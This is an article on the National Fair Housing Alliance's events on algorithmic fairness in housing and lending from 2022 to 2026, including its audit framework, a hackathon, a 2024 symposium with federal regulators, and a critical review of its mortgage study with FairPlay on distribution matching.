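# The National Fair Housing Alliance's Responsible AI Symposium and its other events on algorithmic fairness

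## Why a fair housing organisation began holding events on AI, 2022 to 2023

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is a US civil rights organisation that works against discrimination in housing and lending. It is also the trade association of more than 170 fair housing groups and other members. Since 2022 it has held events on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to measure and reduce differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. Three of them were called the Responsible AI Symposium, held in January 2024, April 2025 and March–April 2026.

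In 2022 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) held events smaller than its later symposium: two webinars on a method for auditing algorithms, and a morning on technology at its annual conference. It held a hackathon in June 2023, and in July Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke about AI at that year's conference. The sources found show no symposium in 2022, and NFHA called the 2024 meeting "inaugural" on its *Responsible AI Symposium* page.

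Lisa Rice, NFHA's president and chief executive, and Michael Akinwumi, the data scientist who leads its technical work, were responsible for most of this. Akinwumi had worked in the industries NFHA was scrutinising. According to his biography in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Virtual Briefing* (2022), he had pioneered the use of machine learning to price car and property insurance and managed a system that recommended products to a bank's customers.

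NFHA's interest in automated decisions long predates these events. In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*, her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Rice (2024) traced it to the organisation's founding in 1988 and to early settlements with the insurers Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate. In the Prudential case, NFHA alleged that the company's scoring system made Black homeowners pay more for insurance than their risk could explain, and NFHA's expert found a way to make the results less discriminatory. A later lawsuit against Facebook over the targeting of housing advertisements convinced NFHA that it had to take a lead on technology. It set up a team of researchers and engineers, first called the Tech Equity Initiative and later the Responsible AI Lab. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Tech Equity Initiative* page, one of the first products the team planned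 was a mortgage pricing tool meant to show that lenders could offer fair prices to women and people of colour.

### Where algorithms decide, and how the law applies

Landlords often buy a score or a recommendation from a tenant screening company, which bases it on an applicant's credit, eviction and criminal records. Mortgage lenders use credit scores, as well as software for underwriting (deciding whether to approve a loan) and pricing (deciding what interest to charge). An automated valuation model, software that estimates what a home is worth, may replace a human appraiser or be used to check an appraiser's work. Advertising platforms affect who sees offers of homes and loans.

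Rice attributes these systems' failures mostly to data. She told the senators that roughly a third of Black and Latino people in the US have no credit score, because they more often borrow from payday lenders and others outside mainstream banking, who often do not report repayments to the credit bureaus. Records of rent payments are usually missing too. Valuation models learn from past sales, including those at depressed prices in neighbourhoods where banks once refused to lend, a practice known as redlining. The models also work best where many similar houses are sold, which in the US tends to mean white suburbs.

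Federal law bans discrimination in housing through the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and in lending through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Barr (2023), in *Furthering the Vision of the Fair Housing Act*, described two ways a lender can break fair lending law. One is disparate treatment, in which the lender treats an applicant differently because of race or another prohibited ground. The other is disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

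Suppose a lender's model does not use race as an input but approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 49 of every 100 Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the control group's, is 49/70, or 0.7. The lender then adds rent payments to the data. The new model predicts defaults just as well and still approves 70 of every 100 white applicants, but it approves 63 of every 100 Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.9. The new model is a less discriminatory alternative because it serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity, and the lender will struggle to justify the old model once the new one exists.

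### The audit framework and the events of 2022

In practice, much depends on whether anyone looks for the better model. NFHA proposed an audit that would cover this question. *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma, 2022) divided the audit into the three stages named in its title.

In the Purpose stage, the auditor examines the problem the company wants to solve: whose interests it serves, what the algorithm will optimise for (such as low default risk or profit), how well the data represent different groups, and where any cut-off score will fall. The auditor may conclude that the system would do too much harm and should not be built.

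In the Process stage, the auditor reviews how the company built the model. The five elements of this stage are the staff's diversity and training, the data, the model itself, its results, and its known limitations. For the model, the auditor requests evidence that the company chose the least discriminatory version that meets its objective. For the results, the auditor compares accuracy and fairness on the training data and on test data, and checks whether anyone can explain individual predictions, particularly the highest and lowest.

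Monitoring begins when the model starts making real decisions. The people who apply may differ from the people in the training data, so the auditor compares the two sets of data, including gaps in the records, and checks whether the fairness measures have changed since launch. The results help determine whether to retrain, patch or retire the model. This stage also covers security, such as protection against attacks that reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

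Akinwumi and colleagues argued that traditional fair lending analysis had often looked narrowly at individual inputs and statistical outputs. Their audit covers the whole system, but it is closer to a list of evidence to collect than to a test because it has no required measure of fairness and no pass mark. Two careful auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) announced the audit on February 17 under a headline that called it the gold standard. Rice, quoted in the same release, said only that NFHA hoped it would become one.

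The first webinar, on March 22, 2022, was open to the public. Kareem Saleh, the founder of FairPlay, a company that sells fairness software to lenders, gave the introduction to machine learning. *A Conceptual Introduction to Machine Learning* (Saleh, 2022) explains that in ordinary programming a person supplies the ingredients and the recipe, while in machine learning the computer gets the ingredients and the outcomes and works out the recipe. The computer needs a target, and a single target is dangerous. A self-driving car whose only goal was to reach its destination would ignore pedestrians, so engineers add safety as a second goal. Saleh similarly proposed training lending models for both a low risk of default and fairness. He reported in his slides that a neural network trained this way gave considerably fairer mortgage outcomes than a standard statistical model or an ordinary neural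 network, and was still very accurate. FairPlay had a commercial interest in that result, and NFHA later researched the question jointly with the company.

Alex Engler, a researcher on leave from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued for audits, which he expected to help against fraud and discrimination. They would mostly not help a person who wants to know why a lender refused a particular mortgage, because an audit explains a system as a whole. In his slides for the webinar, he argued that an audit has to be independent and adversarial, with extensive access to data and code, and that this would often require government action. He compared it with financial accounting, where auditors are legally liable for fraud and backed by a government regulator. Anyone can use NFHA's framework, but it cannot force a company to hand over its model.

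In its *2022 Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) reported a combined attendance of 265 for its two webinars. The second was probably the members-only briefing that NFHA announced for May 10 in *Members Only Virtual Briefing* (2022).

Much less is known about the conference session of July 18, 2022, and no record of what anyone said there has come to light. The advance programme, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2022 National Conference* (2022), lists a half-hour talk on fair algorithms at nine that morning and then a 75-minute panel, "Technology as the New Frontier in an Inclusive Economy". It names no speakers for either. The panel was to discuss how data from the era of legal segregation still shape housing decisions, with facial recognition, predictive policing and credit scoring as examples, and whether technology could widen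 access instead. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in financial services, lists the panel (as "for an Inclusive Economy") among its speaking engagements on its page *National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)*, so one of its staff presumably took part. Rice sat on FinRegLab's board at the time.

In a more practical members' workshop later that morning, NFHA's investigators and its technology team were due to show local groups how to extract data from online property listings automatically and search them for possible violations of fair housing law.

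According to NFHA, by the end of the year Ohio's state government was using the audit framework on its own systems, and Akinwumi's team had used it to audit an automated valuation model. The team had also compared free software tools for reducing bias and studied three in depth, from IBM, Microsoft and the open-source project scikit-fairness. It concluded that each could optimise for only one objective at a time, so none could raise fairness for several groups at once or reduce bias while improving accuracy.

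The same statement introduced a coalition called GATES (Group Acting for Tech Equity Systems), which would bring together researchers, engineers, policymakers, civil rights experts and people from the finance and housing industries. NFHA said that it had already formed the group and would launch it in 2023, and that the group would produce at least three publications a year. No later trace of the name GATES has turned up, and the coalition may never have launched.

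### The hackathon of June 2023

NFHA held a hackathon, a short contest in which teams build or analyse software, from June 16 to 18, 2023, at American University in Washington. In Associations Now's *Housing Group Hosts Hackathon to Promote Tech Equity* (2023), Akinwumi said NFHA held it because algorithms in mortgage underwriting and appraisal can often be biased against people of colour who are buying homes. Any US resident could apply, and WRE News reported beforehand that NFHA would cover travel, meals and lodging for those it selected. About thirty people took part, according to *NFHA Hosts Hackathon to Remove AI Bias in Housing & Lending Sectors* (2023) by UrbanGeekz, which was NFHA's partner in promoting the event.

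The original plan had three problems for the teams to share out, on appraisals, underwriting and algorithmic fairness. Accounts from after the event mention only home valuation. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Winning Team Announced at NFHA's Inaugural Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023) has the five tasks that each team received:

- test an automated valuation model for racial bias in its results;
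- quantify the bias, if there is any;
- identify the features of the model that drive it;
- describe the harm it could do to society;
- recommend policies that would address the bias while the model keeps its performance.

The last task is another form of the search for a less discriminatory alternative. It is difficult because a valuation model is considered accurate if its estimates come close to actual sale prices. If past discrimination has lowered those prices in Black neighbourhoods, as Rice argues, a model can meet that standard and still pass on the undervaluation.

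The judges were John Merrill, the co-founder and chief technology officer of FairPlay; Dominique Harrison, a former director at Citi; Emmanuel Ogundimu, a professor of statistics at Durham University; and Patrick Murck, the president and chief legal officer of Transparent Systems. They gave the first prize of $25,000 to Yoshi Bird, Qilin Tong and Nicholas Bowen, and the second prize of $15,000 to Brandon Lwowski, Celeste Watkins, Bagya Widanagamage and Sai Chaithanya Vadakattu. Members of the other teams got $100 each. NFHA thanked its sponsors in the announcement but did not name them. A press photograph of the runners-up shows a Wells Fargo sign, so the bank may have been a sponsor.

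Akinwumi explained the result in Technical.ly's *Check out the winners of the National Fair Housing Alliance's first Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023). He said the winners were the only team to use several machine learning models to investigate what drove the bias, and that they addressed their policy recommendations to specific federal agencies. They were also the only team, he said, whose members had all worked on the problem together. Neither Technical.ly nor NFHA reported which valuation model the teams had tested or how large a disparity they found, so outsiders could check or build on little of the work. Akinwumi said his team would use some of the ideas in its proposals that year.

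NFHA planned to repeat the event in 2024, according to UrbanGeekz. In a later notice, *Responsible AI Hackathon 2025*, NFHA moved the next one to autumn 2025, with details to follow. It is unclear whether it took place.

### Michael Barr's speech, July 2023

Barr's address on July 18, 2023 is the best documented of these early events, since the full text is available and Banking Dive, a trade news site, covered it independently. The Federal Reserve examines banks for compliance with fair lending law and refers patterns of discrimination to the Department of Justice, so his opinion mattered to the lenders that NFHA wanted to influence. He said he was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board.

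Barr said new sources of data can give "a window into the creditworthiness" of people who have no standard credit history. With machine learning, lenders could use such data cheaply and at scale to lend to people who otherwise cannot borrow. But he warned that using the same methods could also break fair lending law. A model may repeat or amplify the bias in its training data, or make wrong predictions because the data are incomplete or unrepresentative. It may also rely on facts that correlate with race and have too little to do with whether a person will repay. Barr thought these problems were worse when a bank cannot explain how its model reaches a decision.

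His main example was digital redlining, in which a company targets its advertisements using criteria that exclude minority applicants or majority-minority neighbourhoods. He cited NFHA's settlement with Facebook. He also warned of "reverse redlining", in which companies target minority communities with advertisements for more expensive or otherwise inferior products.

Barr said the Federal Reserve would oversee AI in lending decisions through its existing examinations, which look at whether a bank manages the risks of its models properly. He proposed no new rule, and said banks were still in the early days of adopting the technology. He was "fully supportive" of two proposals on home values from several agencies. The first, on June 1, was a rule to ensure the credibility and integrity of automated valuation models. The second, on June 8, was guidance on how lenders might reconsider an appraisal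 that could be deficient because of error, omission or discrimination. Barr also supported special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups, and an update to the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law against redlining and other unequal access to banking.

The hackathon teams began testing a valuation model for bias just two weeks after the agencies proposed their rule on such models. NFHA and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, filed their comments on the proposed rule with the agencies on August 21.

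## The first symposium, January 2024

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) held its first Responsible AI Symposium, "Advancing a Blueprint for Tech Equity", in Washington on January 18 and 19, 2024. In its prospectus for sponsors, NFHA said it expected 150 to 200 people at the Urban Institute, a social policy research organisation. No attendance figure has been found. NFHA presented the meeting as the last event in its campaign for the 55th anniversary of the Fair Housing Act. The Federal Reserve (2024) announced that government offices would open two hours late on January 19 because of winter weather, but that Michael Barr's session would go ahead at 1 p.m.

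### A programme built on the AI Bill of Rights

The title echoes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five non-binding principles for automated systems that affect people's rights and opportunities. In her written Senate testimony, Rice listed it among the policies that NFHA had contributed to or advocated for.

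NFHA gave each principle a panel of its own, and its Responsible AI Lab had divided its work along the same lines.

| Principle | What it asks for | Panel at the symposium | NFHA workstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards | Governing AI | Reliability |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Design and testing that prevent unfair treatment of protected groups | Building a Toolkit for Fairness | Tech Equity |
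| Data privacy | Limits on data collection, and a say for people in how others use their data | Designing with Intentionality | Data Privacy |
| Notice and explanation | Telling people that a system is in use and why it reached its result | Diagramming Outcomes | Explainability |
| Human alternatives | A way to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix mistakes | Designing the OUT | Human-Centered Alternative Systems |

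The last principle matters where valuation models are inaccurate. Rice told senators that the models had "a 15 percent degree of accuracy" in some communities, and that lenders still needed trained human appraisers.

Two panels fell outside this scheme. One was for the release of a mortgage study by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and FairPlay, and the other was a conversation with federal regulators. NFHA also scheduled a fireside chat on the Blueprint itself, another on balancing progress and protection, and a conversation with Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

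The Blueprint lost its official standing in January 2025, when the Trump administration took it off the White House website, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. The same article says the Blueprint had a profound influence on state and local rules. The administration also rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order, which had told agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework. The six areas Kim lists in *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles* include child protection, free speech, intellectual property and American dominance in AI, but none of the six headings mentions discrimination.

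### The announced speakers

NFHA announced 43 confirmed speakers. Eleven came from the federal government, counting one senator, and eleven from companies. Six were NFHA's own staff. The agencies on the list have different powers over housing and credit:

- The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. NFHA announced Barr, its vice chair for supervision.
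- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve system, as its chairman explained to Congress later that year (Gruenberg (2024), in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*). NFHA announced the chairman, Martin Gruenberg.
- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. NFHA announced Michael Hsu, the acting comptroller.
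- The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates the Federal Home Loan Banks and the two big buyers of mortgages, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Orrick's *Director Thompson outlines FHFA's efforts to promote housing access and affordability* (2024). NFHA announced its director, Sandra Thompson.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules on consumer credit, including those under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. NFHA announced Patrice Ficklin and the chief technologist, Erie Meyer.
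- The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Fair Housing Act, as does the Department of Justice. NFHA announced HUD's chief AI officer, Vinay Singh.
- NIST develops technical standards, including a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NFHA announced its chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi, as well as the session with Locascio.

The list included two White House officials, Elizabeth Kelly of the National Economic Council and Deirdre Mulligan, the principal deputy US chief technology officer. It also included Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who sat on the Senate banking committee.

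The companies included the banks JPMorgan Chase and Truist, Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages, and VantageScore and CoreLogic, which supply lenders with credit scores and property data respectively. Zillow, the property website, had two people on the list and Meta had one. FairPlay's two founders were also there, as was Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI.

The researchers included Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, Urban Institute president Sarah Wartell, and the law professors Michele Gilman and Dennis Hirsch. The advocates included Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America.

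The list is impressive for a first event by a housing group. It is evidence of whom NFHA could attract, but weaker evidence of who spoke. Independent reports cover only the regulators' panel, where they place Barr, Gruenberg, Hsu and CFPB director Rohit Chopra, whom NFHA had not listed. They do not mention Thompson.

### What the regulators said

Rice hosted the panel. The four officials agreed that existing law covered banks' use of AI and that their agencies had the power to enforce it. A month before the panel, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, on which all four sat, had named AI an emerging risk for the first time. The fullest account of the panel is American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*.

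Chopra said, "There is no 'fancy technology exception' to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act." The act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give its reasons in an adverse action notice. Chopra concluded that a lender may not use a model too opaque to yield those reasons. He also warned that the CFPB could act against a bank whose chatbot gave customers deceptive information. The bureau had found that many banks' chatbots gave the impression of typing, which makes them seem human.

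Barr said that banks are responsible for complying with the law even when the discrimination comes from another company's software. He also said that regulators need an explanation of how an AI tool reaches lending decisions, and that good results are not enough. If a chief executive chose borrowers by throwing darts at a board, he said, it would not be safe and sound banking even if none of them defaulted. He added that a bank that discriminates should not get a good rating under the Community Reinvestment Act, whatever technology it used.

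As in his 2023 speech, Barr relied on existing expectations for how banks manage model risk, which he said also cover newer techniques such as large language models. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators say banks responsible for ensuring AI complies with law* (2024) quotes him as saying that it "doesn't matter what label you put on it". Hsu also saw no need for new laws, but thought that because the technology was new, banks and regulators needed to talk a lot about how to comply with existing ones. Gruenberg warned Congress to first consider how any new law would affect agencies' existing powers.

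All four said they were hiring or developing staff who understood AI. Chopra wanted more whistleblowers with technical expertise, who could report that a bank had ignored warnings about a discriminatory model.

Recall's *Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Michael Barr speaks on bank regulation* (2024), an automated summary of a recording, suggests that the panel also discussed how the agencies were applying the AI Bill of Rights and Biden's executive order. Neither press report mentions this.

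The regulators' answer settles whether the law applies but leaves open the harder question of how to comply. A lender may know that it should look for a less discriminatory alternative without knowing how long to search, which measure of fairness to use or how much accuracy it may give up. Rice made this complaint in her written testimony less than two weeks later. The agencies had asked for public comments on banks' use of AI in March 2021 and had still issued no guidance in response. They had been "in learning mode for some time", she wrote. Some in the industry wanted guidance too. Mike de Vere, the chief executive of Zest AI, which sells lending software, told Axios (*Government takes on AI in housing*, 2024) that guidance on what to aim for would help. He pointed out that the fairest model would approve everyone, and that no lender could stay in business using it.

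### Who paid

NFHA offered five to seven sponsorships at $50,000 each. A sponsor would get its name on signs, on NFHA's website and in a press release, and either a place on a panel or the chance to introduce one.

NFHA's programme page carries the logos of Zillow, Meta, Truist, Rocket Mortgage and Microsoft, and two more labelled "WF" and "Sbux", presumably Wells Fargo and Starbucks. If all seven paid the advertised price, NFHA raised $350,000, but it has not published what each one gave. Zillow, Meta and Truist also had staff among the announced speakers.

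This might worry people because NFHA investigates companies in these industries and sometimes sues them, yet it offered them a seat on a panel about the harm their systems can do. A company on the panel can steer the discussion towards remedies it finds cheap, such as better software, and away from lawsuits or bans. Appearing alongside its regulators at a civil rights group's event also helps its reputation, whatever it says on stage. NFHA did not indicate on the programme which speakers, if any, had their places through sponsorship, so the audience could not take that into account.

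The argument for including the companies is that they know how the systems work and are usually the only ones who can change them. An outsider may be able to measure a disparity without seeing which data or settings cause it. The litigation against Facebook, now Meta, ended with the company restricting how advertisers could target housing, job and credit advertisements on its platform. Meta later agreed with the Department of Justice to build a system intended to reduce racial bias in who sees those advertisements. Rice told the Senate hearing that writing good legislation would take academics, developers, industry and civil rights groups. Nicholas Schmidt, who founded the fairness software company SolasAI and testified beside her, described data scientists as "drunk on algorithms" and wanted sceptical lawyers and compliance staff in the room to question them.

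Rice complained in her testimony that philanthropies had paid too little attention to these issues, so the event might have been much smaller without corporate sponsors.

The sponsorships do not seem to have silenced NFHA. In the same testimony, Rice described the Facebook litigation and asked Congress to require audits of automated systems in housing and lending, a requirement that would apply to several of the sponsors. Companies could also get onto the programme without paying, since JPMorgan Chase, CoreLogic and VantageScore had speakers but no logo. Subtler influence, for instance on which topics got a panel, would be much harder to detect. NFHA could easily have named the sponsored places, which would have answered part of the objection.

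### Rice's testimony and what followed

Rice testified before the Senate's housing subcommittee on January 31, twelve days after the symposium ended, and referred to it twice. Her written statement quotes Barr as saying on the regulators' panel that some of the data used to train AI "is just wrong" and some "deeply biased". In answer to Senator Robert Menendez, she said she had asked the agency heads about oversight, and that each had told her existing laws effectively govern many aspects of AI. She said they had also told her they needed more resources, staff with the right training and AI tools of their own.

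Rice said NFHA itself had "to comb the globe" for someone to lead its AI team, and found him in Canada. Senator Mike Rounds took up her point about staff, noting that JPMorgan had reported hiring 900 data scientists, 600 machine learning engineers and 200 AI researchers by May 2023. Regulators have to examine the work of banks with staffs that large.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) summarised her requests to Congress under seven headings:

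- strong civil rights protections, with more federal money for oversight and for the organisations that work on it;
- policies from every agency reminding companies that they must test their models for discrimination;
- checks for bias at each stage of a system's life, and compulsory audits;
- training in technology and AI bias for federal staff;
- public access to key data, and explanations of automated decisions;
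- a rule that technology from abroad must meet US civil rights standards;
- ownership by consumers of their personal data, which companies could not reuse for a new purpose without consent.

The second request was the most detailed. Rice wanted the agencies to state that discrimination by an AI model is illegal even if the lender bought the model from someone else, and to specify acceptable ways of testing for it. She also asked for more loan-by-loan records from federal mortgage and appraisal databases, with personal details removed, so that outsiders could look for discrimination. Some of the requests would also benefit NFHA. It could expect to compete for the new money, and Rice recommended its audit framework to Congress.

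Rice differed from the regulators on new laws. She agreed that existing law covered a great deal but saw clear gaps. Her main example was rent-setting software, which pools data from many landlords in an area, so a landlord with few enquiries may still raise the rent because competitors are getting many. She said NFHA was trying to use fair housing and antitrust law against the practice, but that this was not enough.

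Closing the hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Tina Smith, mentioned Biden's executive order and the AI Bill of Rights and said she was "struggling" to see how industry could put such principles into practice. NFHA had built two days of panels around that problem, but without a record of most of them, it is impossible to tell how much progress the speakers made.

No record was found of any speaker or agency making a new commitment at the symposium. The closest was the four regulators' statement that they were adding staff, which they had already begun to do.

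Several federal actions in the following months matched what NFHA wanted. In March, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and Akinwumi welcomed the rules' "alignment with several of NFHA's recommendations" in a statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024). Rice had also asked the agencies that had not signed a 2023 joint statement against algorithmic discrimination to issue a similar one. On April 4, HUD and other agencies jointly pledged to enforce civil rights laws as AI spread. HUD then published guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements.

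Months before the symposium met at the Urban Institute, Biden's executive order had given HUD until about the end of April to issue guidance on both subjects, so the symposium should not get credit for that guidance. Government Executive (2024) reported that the guidance also fulfilled a stipulation of the AI Bill of Rights.

NFHA kept its access to officials and legislators. Rice testified to the House Financial Services Committee on July 23 (Rice 2024, *AI Innovation Explored*). The day before, she was due to join a fireside chat at the FHFA's online event on generative AI in housing finance. Thompson was to open the event, and Akinwumi was listed as a judge of the participants' presentations.

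## The mortgage study announced for the first symposium

The National Fair Housing Alliance set aside an hour on January 18, 2024, the first afternoon of the symposium, to release its mortgage study with FairPlay. When it announced the project on February 28, 2023, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2023) had promised to share the findings at conferences and in publications that year, so the study was running late.

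No slides or recording of the session have turned up, so it is not certain what the audience saw. On January 31 Rice told senators that NFHA had released the research "just this month" and that it could increase fairness and access by about 13 percent for underserved groups, so the main result was public by then. The report, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Unlocking Fairness in Mortgage Decisions* (2024), is dated April 24 and has the words "preliminary findings" printed along its pages. A webinar followed a day later. Most likely the two organisations presented their results in January and wrote them up afterwards.

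*Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, by Merrill, Jones and colleagues, describes how the work was divided. FairPlay's data scientists designed and built the models. NFHA's staff obtained the data from CoreLogic and cleaned it, provided the computing, managed the project, and reviewed the code and mathematics with NFHA's own audit framework. The Wells Fargo Foundation paid for much of the work, and the acknowledgements also list NFHA and unnamed "other sources" as funders. Four of the seven authors worked for FairPlay, and the authors mention no reviewer from outside the project.

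### How distribution matching works

A developer who wants a fairer model can alter the data before training, adjust the scores afterwards, or change what the model optimises for while it trains. Distribution matching changes the training. Normally, a neural network scores a batch of past loans, a formula called the loss function turns its mistakes into a single number, and the training software adjusts the network to make that number smaller. Distribution matching adds a penalty to the number:

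1. The network scores the loans, and the software calculates the prediction error as usual.
2. The software compares how the scores of a protected group and its control group are spread.
3. It multiplies the difference by a weight and adds the result to the prediction error.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the total, and repeats the process.

For one protected group, the loss is therefore

loss = prediction error + λ × D(protected group's scores, control group's scores)

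where D is the difference between the two sets of scores and λ is the weight that the developer gives to fairness. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Each further group adds another term. FairPlay matched Black, Hispanic, and American Indian and Alaska Native borrowers with white borrowers, and women with men, all at the same time.

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, divide the scores into bands. Let p be the share of the protected group in a band, q the share of the control group, and m the average of p and q. Then, adding up over all the bands,

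D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

D is zero only if the two groups have the same share in every band, and it reaches its maximum of 1 if no band contains members of both groups. If there are two bands, and 60% of the protected group but 40% of the control group are in the high-risk band, D is about 0.03. If training narrows the shares to 52% and 48%, D falls to about 0.001. The gap shrinks by 80% but the penalty shrinks by 96%, so the method acts much more weakly on small gaps than on large ones.

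The method matches whole distributions because a lender can move its cut-off. If a lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is below some level, and both groups' scores have the same distribution, it approves the same share of each group wherever it sets that level. The adverse impact ratio (the protected group's approval rate divided by the control group's) is then 1. Likewise, if two groups' interest rates have the same distribution, their average rates are equal. In practice, training only brings the distributions closer together, so the gaps in approval and interest rates narrow but do not close.

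Merrill and colleagues call the method novel, though they acknowledge that Jiang and colleagues proposed a similar penalty in 2020. They prefer distribution matching to methods that train a second, adversarial network against the first, because having to balance the two networks makes training slow and unstable. Distribution matching can also learn from applications that a lender declined, because the penalty needs only the applicants' scores and not whether they would have repaid, which is unknown. In this study, however, FairPlay had no declined applications.

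### The data and the results

The data combined CoreLogic's loan repayment records with the reports lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which include borrowers' race and sex. They covered about 3.8 million loans made between 1987 and early 2021. FairPlay used the 3.2 million from 2010 to 2016 so it could follow each loan for at least four years. It built models for the whole country and separate ones for Los Angeles, where it had 65,250 records.

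The underwriting models predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind within 48 months. Their inputs included the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, debts relative to income, the type of property and the state, but not race or sex. FairPlay used two kinds of network. The linear one adds up weighted inputs, much like a traditional scorecard, while the nonlinear one has a hidden layer of 256 nodes and can pick up combinations of inputs. FairPlay trained both on loans from 2010 to 2014 and tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016, trying 100 settings for each configuration.

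The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who fell behind as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The study measured fairness by the adverse impact ratio when each model approved the five-sixths of borrowers it rated least risky.

| Underwriting model | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, distribution matching | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, distribution matching |
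|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, linear | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| US, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Los Angeles, nonlinear | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The 13 percent that Rice mentioned is the rise from 0.75 to 0.85 as a proportion of 0.75.

A common benchmark for such ratios is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio was used in employment before it was used in lending, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fair Lending?*. The rule does not test for chance, although some people call any ratio below 0.8 statistically significant, as in HousingWire's *Study shows alarming inequality for Black, Native American borrowers*. Chance could easily produce a ratio of 0.7 among a dozen applicants, but it almost certainly would not produce a ratio of 0.95 among a million.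 In the study, the matched nonlinear model for the US has a ratio above 0.8, and the linear one just reaches 0.8. Both Los Angeles models are below 0.8, even though their ratios improved as much as the best national model's.

An example with invented numbers shows what the best national result would mean for applicants. Suppose 800 people from the control group and 200 from the protected group apply, and the lender approves five-sixths of them, about 833 people. With a ratio of 0.75, it approves about 702 people from the control group and 132 from the protected group. With a ratio of 0.85, it approves about 687 and 146, so about 14 approvals shift from the control group to the protected group. The lender could avoid turning away those 14 control group applicants by approving more people overall, but it would have to accept riskier loans. FairPlay did not test this, because it held the share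 of approvals fixed.

### Testing the claims

The most serious weakness is the rounding. FairPlay rounded every AUC and every ratio to the nearest 0.05, "to eliminate false precision". An AUC listed as 0.80 can be anything from 0.775 to 0.825, so a matched model could score almost 0.05 lower than the ordinary one and still appear equal in the table. That would be a considerable loss of accuracy, since an AUC of 0.80 is only 0.30 better than a coin toss. Merrill and colleagues also write that many fairer models equalled the ordinary ones to the second decimal place. This is much better evidence for their claim, but they do not list those models' exact scores, so a reader cannot tell how much fairer each one was.

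Rounding also affects the gains. A rise from 0.75 to 0.85 could be anywhere from 6% to 21%, and the national linear model's rise from 0.75 to 0.80 could be close to nothing. The table nevertheless gives the gains to two decimal places, as 13.33% and 6.67%.

FairPlay also chose its best models by how they performed on the loans from 2015 and 2016, then reported their results on those same loans. Selecting the best of many attempts and reporting its results on the same data tends to overstate its performance. The effect is probably small for the national models, which were tested on many loans, and larger for Los Angeles.

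The data contained no rejected applicants, so the study treated the safest five-sixths of mortgage recipients as approved and the riskiest sixth as rejected. It therefore measures how a model would rank people whom lenders had accepted, and cannot identify anyone whom a lender turned away but the new model would approve. Its ratios also do not show an improvement on what lenders do now, because the study measures gains against FairPlay's own ordinary model. HousingWire reported that FairPlay had calculated a ratio of 84.4% for Black homebuyers from real applications in 2020 and 2021. The best matched model reached about the same ratio, but the two figures are not comparable because they cover different people and years.

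NFHA claimed more in its publicity than the study showed. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024) begins with the claim that such techniques "can eliminate bias in mortgage underwriting without compromising accuracy". The models narrowed the gap but left a good part of it. In the same release, Saleh said that approval rates for Black and Hispanic homebuyers could rise by 5–13% "with no corresponding increase in risk". The study measured a ratio of approval rates, not the rates themselves. In the example above, the ratio rises by 13% and the protected group's approval rate by 11%. The claim about risk is also an inference. AUC measures how well a model ranks all borrowers, and two models with the same AUC can approve groups of people with different default rates. Merrill and colleagues report neither the default rate among approved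 borrowers nor the lender's profit.

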